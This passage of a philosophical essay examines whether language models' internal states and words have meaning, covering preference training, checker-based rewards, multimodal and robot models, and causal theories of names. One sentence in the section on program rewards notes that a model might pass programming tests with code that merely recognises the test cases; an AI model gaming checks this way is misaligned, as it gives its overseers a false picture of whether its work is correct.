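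### A true answer and a false one

Suppose the question is "What makes a bull charge at the cape?" A base model that follows its corpus gives "the colour" a probability of 0.7 and "the movement" 0.3. A human rater compares the two answers and prefers "the movement", which is true. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the base model and trains another copy to lower this loss:

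L = −log σ(β [log(p(T) / p₀(T)) − log(p(F) / p₀(F))])

T is the answer the rater preferred and F is the other answer. The model in training assigns them probabilities p(T) and p(F), and the frozen copy assigns them p₀(T) and p₀(F). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because smaller changes are enough to lower the loss.

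At first the two copies assign the same probabilities, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If β is 0.5 and training moves the probabilities to 0.6 for "the movement" and 0.4 for "the colour", the loss falls to about 0.428. Each update raises the log probability of the true answer relative to that of the false one, and the updates get smaller as the gap grows. Pretraining on the original sentences would have moved the probability of "the colour" back towards 0.7.

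The formula for this loss contains nothing about bulls either. If the rater had preferred "the colour", the same calculation would have pushed the model towards the falsehood. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore base their argument on the reason for the rater's choice. Developers commonly ask raters to judge answers on helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. A single pair might only teach the model a phrase, but over many pairs on different subjects, states that distinguish true answers from false ones will keep helping to lower the loss. Those states then persist because they carry information about the facts. On a selected-effects theory, carrying that information is their function, and they misrepresent when they don't fit the facts.

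The argument doesn't require the model to be reliable. A model that often invents things can still have such states, just as a poor detector can still have the function of detecting something. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to subjects on which training emphasised accuracy. They think helpfulness and harmlessness also involve the world, since advice helps only if it works. I find this last point less convincing, because a rater can judge whether a recipe looks useful without cooking it.

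Preference training doesn't have to create these states from nothing. Laubrock's comparison of base and post-trained models suggested that post-training often makes better use of information the model already has. That information could still take on a new function. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and they now do both.

### Whether a short stage of training can matter

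In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" could make the difference between having content and lacking it. Pretraining takes most of the computing power and produces most of a model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that abilities and content are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content and a system could do impressive things without having such states. This answers the objection as Grindrod put it.

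*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises a related doubt by describing fine-tuning as more token prediction on specialised data, sometimes with human feedback to determine the correct completion. This is accurate for instruction tuning, in which people supply good answers and the model learns to predict them with the same loss as in pretraining. DPO is different because it can make an answer less probable even if the answer is common in the text.

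The argument from post-training doesn't depend on the loss function. If a developer hired chemists to write only true answers, ordinary prediction training on those answers would also retain model states because those states fit the facts. So would pretraining on a corpus after a developer had removed its false documents. Williams says that human feedback selects against semantically inappropriate outputs because they are inappropriate, whereas pretraining does not. When developers choose pretraining text partly for its accuracy, this contrast no longer neatly separates pretraining from human feedback.

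### Rewarding what raters believe

A rater who judges an answer about bulls compares it with their own belief, which may be false. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards the beliefs people express in text and annotations. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that truths about the world reach a model only through the people who supply its data and ratings, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

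When raters share a mistake, a state that tracks their beliefs fits their choices better than one that tracks the facts, just as with mistakes that sources share in pretraining. Developers can ask three people about each pair and follow the majority, which doesn't correct a mistake that all three share but does reduce the effect of mistakes they make independently. If each rater is independently wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time.

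The objection is right about shared mistakes, but it is less clear that a state must be about the raters' beliefs when those beliefs are true. A pupil also earns marks by agreeing with a teacher. A pupil who writes that uranium is lighter than water is wrong about uranium, not about the teacher, and a true answer is still true if the teacher marks it wrong. However, the pupil also learns about metals in other ways, so the content of the pupil's thoughts doesn't depend on the marks alone.

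For a model, the best substitute is to base the ratings on varied evidence, such as measurements, maps and court records, for the same reason that independent observations help in pretraining. A network could also track the facts in one state and predict the raters' errors in another. This would lower the loss as much as tracking only the raters' beliefs, so a model that agreed perfectly with the raters might still be tracking the facts.

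### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu accepts that raters bring norms about the world into training, but objects that the connection to the world still belongs to the raters, not the model. A frog that detects a fly also eats it or goes hungry. In preference training, a person with experience of the world judges a piece of text, and the model receives only a signal that makes similar text more or less probable. Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics applies only where selection puts an organism in contact with the things its states are about. Nobody had to state this condition when the theory was about frogs and bees, because they always met it.

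This objection combines two complaints, that the model's standard of success comes from someone else and that the model has no contact with what it describes. Suppose a trainer hides explosives in a suitcase and gives a sniffer dog a treat for sitting beside it. The dog has no use for explosives, and the treat depends on the trainer's belief about which suitcase contains them. Still, it seems natural to say that the dog has learned to detect explosives and makes a mistake when it sits beside a suitcase without explosives. A standard of success can therefore come from someone else. But the dog smells the suitcase, while a text-trained model never encounters what it describes, so the objection has to rest on the second complaint.

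Cojocariu argues that a fly controls the frog's detector while it is present, since the detector stops responding when the fly is gone, whereas fires are only among the distant causes of a model's weights. To illustrate the difference, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 times Earth's and going outside unprotected is fatal, so the settlers gradually come to use words like "heavy" and "outside" differently. The model may keep recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing.

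The example shows that the model's states do not follow changes in its surroundings, but not that they are about nothing. Cojocariu calls the model a map of Earth carried to Mars, but such a map is still about Earth. A settler who lost contact with Earth would likewise still have beliefs about it, though outdated ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière would add that a model's states can acquire their meaning through other people and still have that meaning whether or not anyone interprets them. The Mars example therefore does not supply the missing argument that reference requires one's own encounters with the world.

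### The same weights without the ratings

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a case they call lucky pre-training, in which a pretrained model happens to have the same weights as a post-trained one. Both models might give "the movement" a probability of 0.6, and no test of the finished models could distinguish them. But on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, only the post-trained model has the content that comes from preference training.

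The argument from post-training therefore explains why certain weights persisted. It doesn't imply that a model with the right training history will answer better than one that got its weights by chance.

A more realistic version of the case is distillation, in which developers train one model to predict text that another model has written. Suppose a model with preference training answers "the movement" 60 per cent of the time. A student model that learns only to predict its answers will therefore also give "the movement" a probability of about 60 per cent. Raters shaped the student's training text, but they never compared the student's own answers.

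Anyone who defends the argument from post-training has to accept one of two results when a student model is trained on text from a model tuned on human ratings. If the raters' influence through that text can give the student's states functions that involve the world, then careful writers should be able to do the same through ordinary text, which would strengthen the case for pretraining. If it can't, two chatbots that behave almost identically could differ in whether their states have content, just because one company used ratings and another used distillation.

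### Rewards from a program

Developers can also have a program check the model's answers and reward those that pass. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which it made by training a base model this way, without human ratings or example solutions. For mathematics problems, the program compared the model's final answer with a known one, and for programming problems, it ran the model's code on test cases.

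In this method the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose it writes eight answers to a problem and two pass. In a simple version, a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failures less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average, which is 0.75 for a pass and 0.25 for a failure. This resembles an animal learning from feedback more closely than pretraining does, because the model produces an answer and the result affects whether it produces similar ones again. DPO doesn't work this way when it uses a fixed set of answers that the model being trained did not write.

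Whether such rewards avoid the objection about beliefs depends on the check:

| Task | What the program checks | Where a false belief could affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Find two factors of 391 | Whether they multiply to 391 | The design of the checker |
| Prove a theorem in a formal language | Whether each step follows the rules | The design of the checker |
| Write code that identifies leap years | Whether its results match stored answers | The stored answers |
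| Name the capital of Australia | Whether the name matches a stored answer | The stored answers |

A program can reward a model for factoring 391 into 17 and 23 even if nobody knew the answer in advance or a rater believes 391 is prime. But a person who thinks every fourth year is a leap year might record 1900 as one, and training would then reward models for the same mistake. A reward for naming capitals also relies on human belief, which a program applies automatically.

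The checks that don't depend on beliefs mostly cover programs and mathematics. When a checker runs code, the result depends on what the computer does, whatever anyone has written about it. A model's states that anticipate the result can therefore be causally connected to computers and held to a standard that doesn't depend on belief. Proofs also have a strict standard, but numbers don't cause anything, so a causal account must be extended to cover thoughts about them, in people as well as in models. Training on code or proofs gives a function to a state about Warsaw or uranium only if that state helps with the checked tasks.

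A checker can also have faults. If it accepted certain invalid proofs, training would favour those proofs too, and a model might pass a programming test with code that merely recognises the test cases. It may then be unclear whether a state in the model tracks correct solutions or accepted ones. When the checker is sound and the tests are thorough, correct and accepted solutions are almost always the same. Such checkers and tests are easiest to build for subjects with explicit rules, a feature that Coelho Mollo and Millière also find helpful in games.

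### Pictures and borrowed bodies

The usual proposal is that models trained only on text lack sensory experience. To test this, suppose that the castaways in the octopus story replace their telegraph with a "sensorigraph", which sends pictures and sounds along the cable with the words. The octopus notices that "coconut" often accompanies a certain pattern in the picture signal. It learns to predict one from the other, and could send A a convincing picture of a coconut. But matching one set of signals with another does not explain how either set comes to be about coconuts.

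The octopus story shows only that sensory signals aren't enough by themselves. A human brain also receives signals through the optic nerve and other nerves, and we don't conclude from this that its states are about nothing. On a teleosemantic theory, the octopus still lacks a history that gives its states the function of tracking coconuts.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns pictures and captions into vectors. A training batch of four captioned pictures gives 16 possible picture-caption pairs. Training moves the two vectors in each of the four matching pairs closer together and those in each of the 12 mismatched pairs further apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training connects words with pictures but is unlikely to produce functions that involve the world.

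This verdict is hard to reconcile with their argument that pretraining can favour states that track the hidden causes of text. A photograph and the caption "a coconut" usually go together because there was a coconut in front of the camera. A state that tracks coconuts would help CLIP match them, so the argument should apply to CLIP too. The causal route from object to photograph is also shorter, and Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that images might give more direct access to properties such as shape. CLIP shares the base model's problem with errors, since training rewards it for matching a photograph of a coyote with the caption "a wolf" if that is what someone wrote. It therefore seems at least as good a candidate as a base model.

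Cojocariu agrees that adding a camera is not enough, but for a different reason. Animals encounter things one after another, from a particular place and with something at stake, whereas training processes large batches of data in parallel. These differences could well matter to experience, but it is less obvious why they should matter to reference, unless reference requires experience.

Connecting a language model to a robot can also leave the model's states unchanged. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me a sponge" into simple steps, and a separate controller carries them out. If the robot drops the sponge, that changes nothing in the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting the model to the robot does not change what its states refer to.

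### Training perception and action together

Other robot models learn to control movement themselves. The developers of RT-2 and OpenVLA began with models that already handled language and images, then fine-tuned them to turn camera images and instructions into actions. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series more interesting than the systems they first discussed. These models train on images, language, the positions of the robot's joints, records of its movements and descriptions of whole tasks. They argue that at least some of the models' internal states persist because those states help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result.

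Such states are more like the frog's than a base model's are. A state that guides a gripper towards a cup succeeds only if the cup is there, whatever anyone has written about where it is. But a robot can learn to move by imitating recorded demonstrations, and then training scores its movements against the recordings. RT-2 represents movements as tokens, so its developers could train it with ordinary token prediction. When a robot learns by imitation, the cup affects training through what the demonstrator did, much as facts affect pretraining through what writers wrote. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, which also learned from the robot's own successes and failures, so that a missed grasp can itself change the weights.

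*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that richer models of the world will not produce meaning, because a world model is "a representation without a practice". Every model leaves out some detail, and the paper holds that only people determine which omissions are correct. Learning from outcomes weakens this argument a little. A robot that ignores a cup's colour can still pick it up, but one that ignores the handle's position may drop it, and training will correct only the second omission. People still decide that the robot should pick up cups, so someone who locates meaning in human practices can accept all of this and still not be persuaded that richer models produce meaning.

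Action can give a robot model's states a clear function, but only for some subjects. Handling cups could help make one of its states represent cups, but it does little for states about Warsaw or the year 1900. Those states may keep whatever content they had from the model's earlier training on text. The argument about pretraining therefore still matters for most of what such a model can discuss.

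### Which part of an agent has content

Many current systems combine one or more language models with search tools, stored notes and programs they can run. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has content. It could be the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a process in which the system uses tools over time.

Suppose an agent searches for news of a reactor, writes "shut" in a file, and reads the file a day later to answer a question, after the reactor has restarted. The note is now false, but training never acted on it, so it has no selection history of its own. One could say that the note gets its content from the model that wrote it, as a diary does from its writer. But if developers had trained the whole agent on completed tasks, they would also have reinforced its habit of writing and consulting notes. The note could then have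 a function within the larger system, as a new neural connection can in an animal. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

They also ask whether a model's contents match human concepts at all. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises the similar possibility that reference might not require the human kind of involvement with the world. Training with ratings and checkers gives a model more ways to acquire unfamiliar contents, since its states may track whatever combination of features led to a reward. To keep such proposals from being too easy to make, Coelho Mollo and Millière require any theory of content to distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify which states have content, and help predict the results of interventions.

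For example, suppose raters usually chose answers that were both true and confidently written, and preference training left a model with an internal state that is strong for those answers. The state should also be strong for hesitant true answers if it represents truth, or for confident false ones if it represents confidence. A researcher might find that it is weak in both cases, and that strengthening it makes the model treat an answer as both true and well put. Neither "true" nor "confident" would then describe the state's content, which might be a property that people have no word for.

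## Reference inherited from the people who wrote the text

The search for meaning has so far focused on a model's internal states, but it can also start from the model's words. The names on a printed page refer to things even though the page has no internal states. A model's words might refer to things too, if its output continues the practice of the people who wrote its training text.

Grindrod recommends this approach in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. A theory of mental content has to explain how states can be about things without relying on existing meanings. But a word already has a meaning in the language its speakers share, so using it meaningfully may require less than having a mental state with content. Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model's internal states functions that involve the world, partly because a network could learn to predict an uninterpreted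 language just as well, but argues that the model's words can be meaningful anyway.

### From a baby's name to a model's output

Many philosophers once held that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. On John Searle's version, "Aristotle" refers to the person who fits enough of these descriptions, such as "the teacher of Alexander". In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to someone even if they know almost nothing about him or have false beliefs about him. If someone's only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb, their use of "Einstein" still refers to him rather than to whoever did invent it.

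Kripke proposed instead that names refer through a chain of uses. Someone names a person or thing, others learn the name from them, and each later use depends on earlier ones. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, using the example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano.

In nineteenth-century Italy, a couple named their son Giuseppe Peano. Friends and colleagues learned the name from people who already used it, and later mathematicians learned it from them or from books. Suppose someone then writes an article that says only "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke, a student who has never heard of Peano, reads the article and texts the claim to a friend. If descriptions determined reference, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But Luke seems to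 have said something false about Peano, because the name reached him, through the article, from people who used it for Peano.

Suppose a developer puts the same article into a training corpus, and the model later outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The weights make the name likely here because of the article, and the article contains the name because its author learned it from other people. The route back to Peano is the same as Luke's, except that the last step has a network in place of a reader.

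Kripke's account also fits words for kinds of things. Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech and have the same vague idea of both. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" refers to beeches even when that person uses it. Putnam thought this was because ordinary speakers defer to people who can tell the trees apart.

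Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because these are the liquids people on each planet have been talking about. As in the permutation argument, two identical models, one trained on texts from each planet, could therefore use "water" for different liquids.

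### What it takes to join the practice

Mandelkern and Linzen reject the argument that a model cannot refer because it receives only strings of symbols. The strings have histories that can connect them to things, even if the model has no access to those histories. But Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models' words do refer. In their view, whether a model refers to Peano when it uses "Peano", for example, depends on whether it belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him.

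They give some reasons to think it might. Perhaps members of a community need to draw certain inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". A language model should be able to do this, since connections between words are what it learns best. ChatGPT also takes part in conversations in ordinary ways. This second reason applies less to a base model, which might continue a question with more questions.

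Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and sends messages in response to brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to use the screen competently and writes, among other things, "Get me out of here!" and the false sentence about Peano. They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our community and can refer to Peano. The example is a useful reply to the view that isolation alone prevents reference. But Izzy is a person and apparently wants to get out, and our willingness to include Izzy may depend on these facts rather than on the messages.

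### Whether someone must intend to preserve reference

Kripke required people who learn a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from, because he thought a causal chain alone was not enough to preserve reference. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, a causal chain connects the emperor to your use of the name, but you are talking about an aardvark. Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that Kripke's requirement seems to exclude language models, unless they can have such intentions or Kripke was wrong to require them.

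Mandelkern and Linzen reply that speakers need, at most, an implicit intention to conform to their community's use. If they had to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, Luke would refer to Gödel. Nor do they need explicit thoughts about reference, since young children use names successfully without having any. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have the implicit intention.

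The philosopher Steffen Koch proposed in 2025 that a model's design can take the place of a speaker's intention to use a name as others do. In a passage quoted in Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Koch argues that people keep a name's reference constant through this intention, while developers build models to apply words as the training text does. On this view, a model needs only a reliable tendency to continue existing uses, which pretraining supplies. If a corpus contains both histories of France and discussions of *Animal Farm*, where Napoleon is a pig, keeping the two uses of the name apart lowers a network's loss.

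Wheeler objects that training doesn't treat the texts as sentences about anything. It uses them only as evidence about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring about their content. Wheeler supports this partly with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence, but the general point about the loss is right. However, the comparison overlooks that the model doesn't produce a count, but produces the name "Peano" in the kinds of contexts where people use it for Peano. Koch can accept that training never treats a sentence as a sentence, so long as it preserves how people use the name.

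Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a broader case for intentions in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Suppose that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they assume that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her listeners would more naturally interpret it another way.

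They extend this to all language, because even an unambiguous word could have meant something else under other conventions, and a speaker has to latch on to one set of conventions. The intention can be implicit. Sita has two concepts, one for the animal and one for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in one of them leading to the utterance. They argue that a language model has nothing comparable, because it has only been trained to predict tokens and it encodes "bat" in the same vector whatever the word means. They conclude that its outputs are meaningless, and that readers give them an "ersatz" meaning by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them.

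The claim about vectors is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Later layers add information from the context, so "bat" will have different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket. If an implicit intention is just a connection from one of two internal representations to a word, a network could have something similar. A researcher could test this by replacing the vector from the cave sentence with the one from the cricket sentence and checking whether the model then writes about wickets instead of wings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the two vectors only reflect different patterns of word use and are not concepts of an animal and a piece of equipment. But that answer brings back the earlier dispute about internal states, which starting from words was supposed to avoid.

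### Consumers of names and reproducers of words

Grindrod turns to two theories that could make such intentions unnecessary. Gareth Evans thought Kripke's condition gave the wrong result for names like "Madagascar". Europeans apparently took this name from part of mainland Africa and mistakenly applied it to the island. They meant to keep the old reference, but the name now refers to the island.

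Evans later explained names through naming practices, in which a community associates a body of information with a name. Producers deal directly with the thing named and add information about it, while consumers store information from the practice and use the name without such dealings. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name "Aristotle". The name refers to whatever the producers dealt with, not whatever best fits the information, so some of the information may be false.

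In Grindrod's version of this theory, a model has to store the relevant information and use it flexibly. Pretraining seems to be enough for this, since even BERT and GPT-2 had some success at recognising, for example, that "Barbara" in a sentence is a person and "NHS" an organisation. Models would be unusual language users because they would only ever be consumers of names, not producers. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which of several practices a name belongs to. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later events, such as how the conversation continues, might settle it instead. This could work for a long answer about Napoleon, but it would help little with a single ambiguous sentence that has nothing after it.

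Millikan's theory of language requires even less of the speaker's mind. On her account, speakers keep reproducing a word because it does something that benefits both them and their hearers, which she calls its stabilising function. A particular use of the word gets its meaning from this history of reproduction and needs no accompanying mental state. A model's words have meaning in this way only if their function helps explain why the model reproduces them. Grindrod argues that it does, because pretraining makes a network sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word. A bigram model, which chooses each word using only the one before it, is sensitive to too few of these factors for its words to qualify.

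This contrast is hard to maintain without looking inside the network. The name "Peano" is in the corpus because it helped people talk about Peano, and that history helps explain why a bigram model outputs the name too. To exclude the bigram model, Grindrod must also claim that a large network tracks what words are for, not only where they occur. Testing this would require the same kinds of experiments as before.

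### Copies and new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, do not require a model to belong to a community for its words to refer. They begin with a page of a biography that falls out, blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied by accident. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this derivative reference because it depends on the biographer's reference. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference.

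Lederman and Mahowald distinguish whether an agent refers from whether a word refers. A parrot that has learned a sentence about Peano presumably doesn't refer to anyone, but the name it repeats seems to refer to Peano. If ants happen to trace the same sentence in sand, the name doesn't refer to anyone, because it has no connection to anyone's earlier use of it.

A language model often writes sentences that nobody has written before, so copying whole texts can't account for all of its meaningful output. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that copies single words at random from a corpus. Each word keeps its reference, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the whole sentence meaningless because its words came together by chance. A second program takes the same sentence from a text and replaces the name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This new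 sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model's new sentences are meaningful if the model is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. Intelligible text has to be more than grammatical, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Their rough test is whether the model would produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and gibberish when trained on gibberish. Large language models seem to pass. Base models, which have only been pretrained, can pass too, so on this account pretraining is enough for a model to produce meaningful sentences.

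Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but argue that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. As in the permutation argument, a model trained on English* could end up with the same weights as one trained on English.

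But this test would also exclude photocopies. A photocopier would make the same marks if the words in *Silent Spring* meant something else, and we would then give the copy those other meanings. The example changes what the text means without making it unintelligible, since the people who wrote the English* text would understand both it and the model's output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a stronger argument when they point out that a copier has to preserve a text's meaning. A model that combines thousands of texts into a new sentence has no single original whose meaning it could preserve.

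### A name that no text contains

Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody who wrote the training text called Robespierre that, so there was no earlier reference for the name to inherit.

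In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and describes them. Neither the names nor the parts existed before. Lederman and Mahowald didn't test this, but assumed that models could do it in order to see what would follow. They consider four places where human intentions might still enter:

- People's ratings during post-training might supply the intention. Lederman and Mahowald expect that base models could do the task well enough too.
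- The model's creators might intend its words to refer.
- The user who writes the prompt might intend the new name to refer to whoever best fits the description. But a program could produce the same prompt by accident, and the name would still seem to refer.
- Readers might give the name its reference. This is the option they find most promising, but it has trouble explaining why the same words in windblown sand don't refer.

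The proposal about creators resembles Wheeler's own view. Wheeler describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank's computer sends messages addressed to "Samuel", and each message refers to one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank is thinking of either. Wheeler holds that the general intentions behind the system are enough to settle which Samuel is meant. He argues that ChatGPT's answers can similarly be true or false because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers. Such intentions could also allow new names to refer, just as a thermometer can indicate a temperature nobody has thought about.

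Lederman and Mahowald find it odd that the same model's words would then have meaning if one team built it as a chatbot, but not if another team built it to measure how probable sentences are. Meaning would depend on outsiders, as it does with deployment functions, but this is less of a problem for words than for internal states, because people generally expect the meanings of words to depend on other people. Wheeler's account of names is a bigger weakness. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT uses names roughly as Searle described, by finding whoever fits a set of descriptions. If so, a model that learned about Peano only from the mistaken article would use his name to refer to Gödel.

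Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation of "Marion Starlight" may be that GPT-4 intends the name to stand for Robespierre. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. On this view, an apple has no desire to fall, because gravity explains its fall just as simply and predicts more. By contrast, attributing an intention to GPT-4 would help predict how it answers further questions about Marion Starlight. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions.

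A less dramatic explanation may be that models introduce names by description, as people often do, for example when they call whoever built a ruined tower "the Builder". The training text contains many such introductions, in novels, proofs and police reports, and a model can continue this practice as well as the use of particular names. "Marion Starlight" would then get its reference from surrounding words that do have a history, such as "Committee of Public Safety". Names for the parts of a new picture could work the same way.

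However, GPT-4 also attributed a famous pamphlet defending the third estate to Marion Starlight. That sounds more like the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution, so the description as a whole may fit nobody. If a person had written it, we would ask whom they had in mind. The closest equivalent in a model would be an internal state that determined which facts it gave. Researchers could look for a state connected with Robespierre, replace it with one connected with Danton and check whether the facts changed to match. If no state corresponded to one particular person, the name might refer to nobody, even if readers can easily guess who it is.

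### Water, oxygen and the word "here"

Ostertag doubts that a word's history can determine its reference even for people. History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ around when people used the word. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because whenever people used the word around H2O, they were around oxygen too.

Deferring to experts doesn't easily solve this. Chemists sometimes say "water" when they want a glass of drinking water. Even at work, they accept ordinary isotopic variation when they need a warm bath for a reaction, but not in an isotope-sensitive experiment. Speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and Ostertag argues that history alone can't explain how they do.

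This is a good objection to history as a complete theory of reference. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models inherit reference, because a model starts from a word that people already use for the liquid and not for oxygen. A model doesn't have to settle again what the word refers to, whether people settled it through their interest in something to drink and wash with or in some other way. It does have to take over people's use of the word, and Kripke's condition concerns whether it can do that without an intention.

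Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, argue that the causal theory covers only a narrow class of words, mainly proper names and words for natural kinds. Tracing the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead to concepts in people's minds rather than to an object that someone named. Words like "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and it isn't clear where a language model is. This is a real limitation, and inheritance can't remove it, because past uses of "here" referred to many different places.

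Baggio and Murphy also object that models process tokens, which are often only parts of words and may have no history of their own. But a photocopier processes patterns of light and dark, and its copies still have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue that if a program trained on single letters reliably produced real words, its training would be no reason to deny that they were words.

Baggio and Murphy's deeper disagreement is that they think people, rather than words, refer. In their view, how a word refers depends on its users' minds, and language models lack the necessary mental structures. Yet they want to be able to call a model's biography of Peano true or false without the answer depending on who interprets it. They therefore suggest that a model's text can be *about* electrons or Peano in the same way as a human text, although neither the model nor its words refer. This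 is fairly close to what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted, since on both accounts the false sentence about Peano is false because of what Peano did.

### How an inherited name could guide a model

Even if a chain of uses connects a name to the right thing, it doesn't explain how a model uses the name well. Rhee argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that speakers associate a name with a "referential profile", which includes descriptions, memories, inferences and ways of correcting mistakes. To handle a sentence about "Paris", a model may need the profile of the French capital or of Paris, Texas, and may need the part about the city's history or the part about its street plan. The chain doesn't explain how the model selects the relevant parts and suppresses the rest.

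In Rhee's account, pretraining turns the relations among words in people's writing into numerical relations spread across many weights. The same weights may belong to several profiles, and the context determines which profiles become active. Rhee treats entity-like features inside models as indirect evidence for this, and concludes only that models may have a derivative form of reference. This usefully adds to the causal theory, but explaining how a model uses "Paris" competently is different from explaining why the name refers to Paris, since Luke referred to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

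Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, brings the two explanations together. Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which connects text with the world. The main positions differ in what they allow:

| Position | Inferential semantics | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | None |
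| 3 | Yes | Internal structure that matches the world |
| 4 | Yes | Chains of human use |
| 5 | Yes | Human feedback, so only chatbots refer |
| 6, Søgaard's own | Yes | Both internal structure and chains of use |

Søgaard rejects the fifth position because it could give two identical models different semantics, and criticises the fourth for being too permissive. A network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal link to its training text as a much better network. Similarly, two networks might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Their causal links to the text are the same, but only the first has learned something relevant. These cases count against the claim that a causal chain is enough for understanding, but count less against the claim that words refer, because words can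 refer even when the machine producing them, such as a photocopier, understands nothing.

On the sixth position, chains of use fix the reference of proper names, and internal structure fixes the reference of words such as colour terms. This division is sensible because two obscure people with similar lives might have almost the same place in any structure. But the part about colour has the same gap as Søgaard's earlier argument, since a match between a language model and an image network only connects two representations to each other. Søgaard now calls this connection weak reference and claims evidence only for that.

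Among people, inherited reference does seem to extend to internal states, since Luke can have a false belief about Peano, not just send a false message. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a proposal by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that could extend this to models. It says that a system can denote the dominant source of a set of information it received in training. If a model associates "Peano" with information from 1,000 passages, of which 900 derive from Peano and 100 from Gödel, the whole set would be about Peano, including the parts that are true only of Gödel. The information associated with a very common name like "Muhammad" might have no dominant source, unless the network keeps separate information for different people with that name.

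Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that not every effect represents its cause, and this objection is serious for internal states. The model's output can continue people's practice of using "Peano" as a name, but a pattern of activation can't inherit reference in the same way, because nobody uses it as a name. Luke's mind presumably does something with the name that makes it part of a belief. Pretraining might lead a network to do something similar, but it might also produce a state that tracks only how people use the word. In that case, the model could produce a false sentence about Peano without having any internal state that misrepresented him.

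## Whether a function acquired in training is a norm

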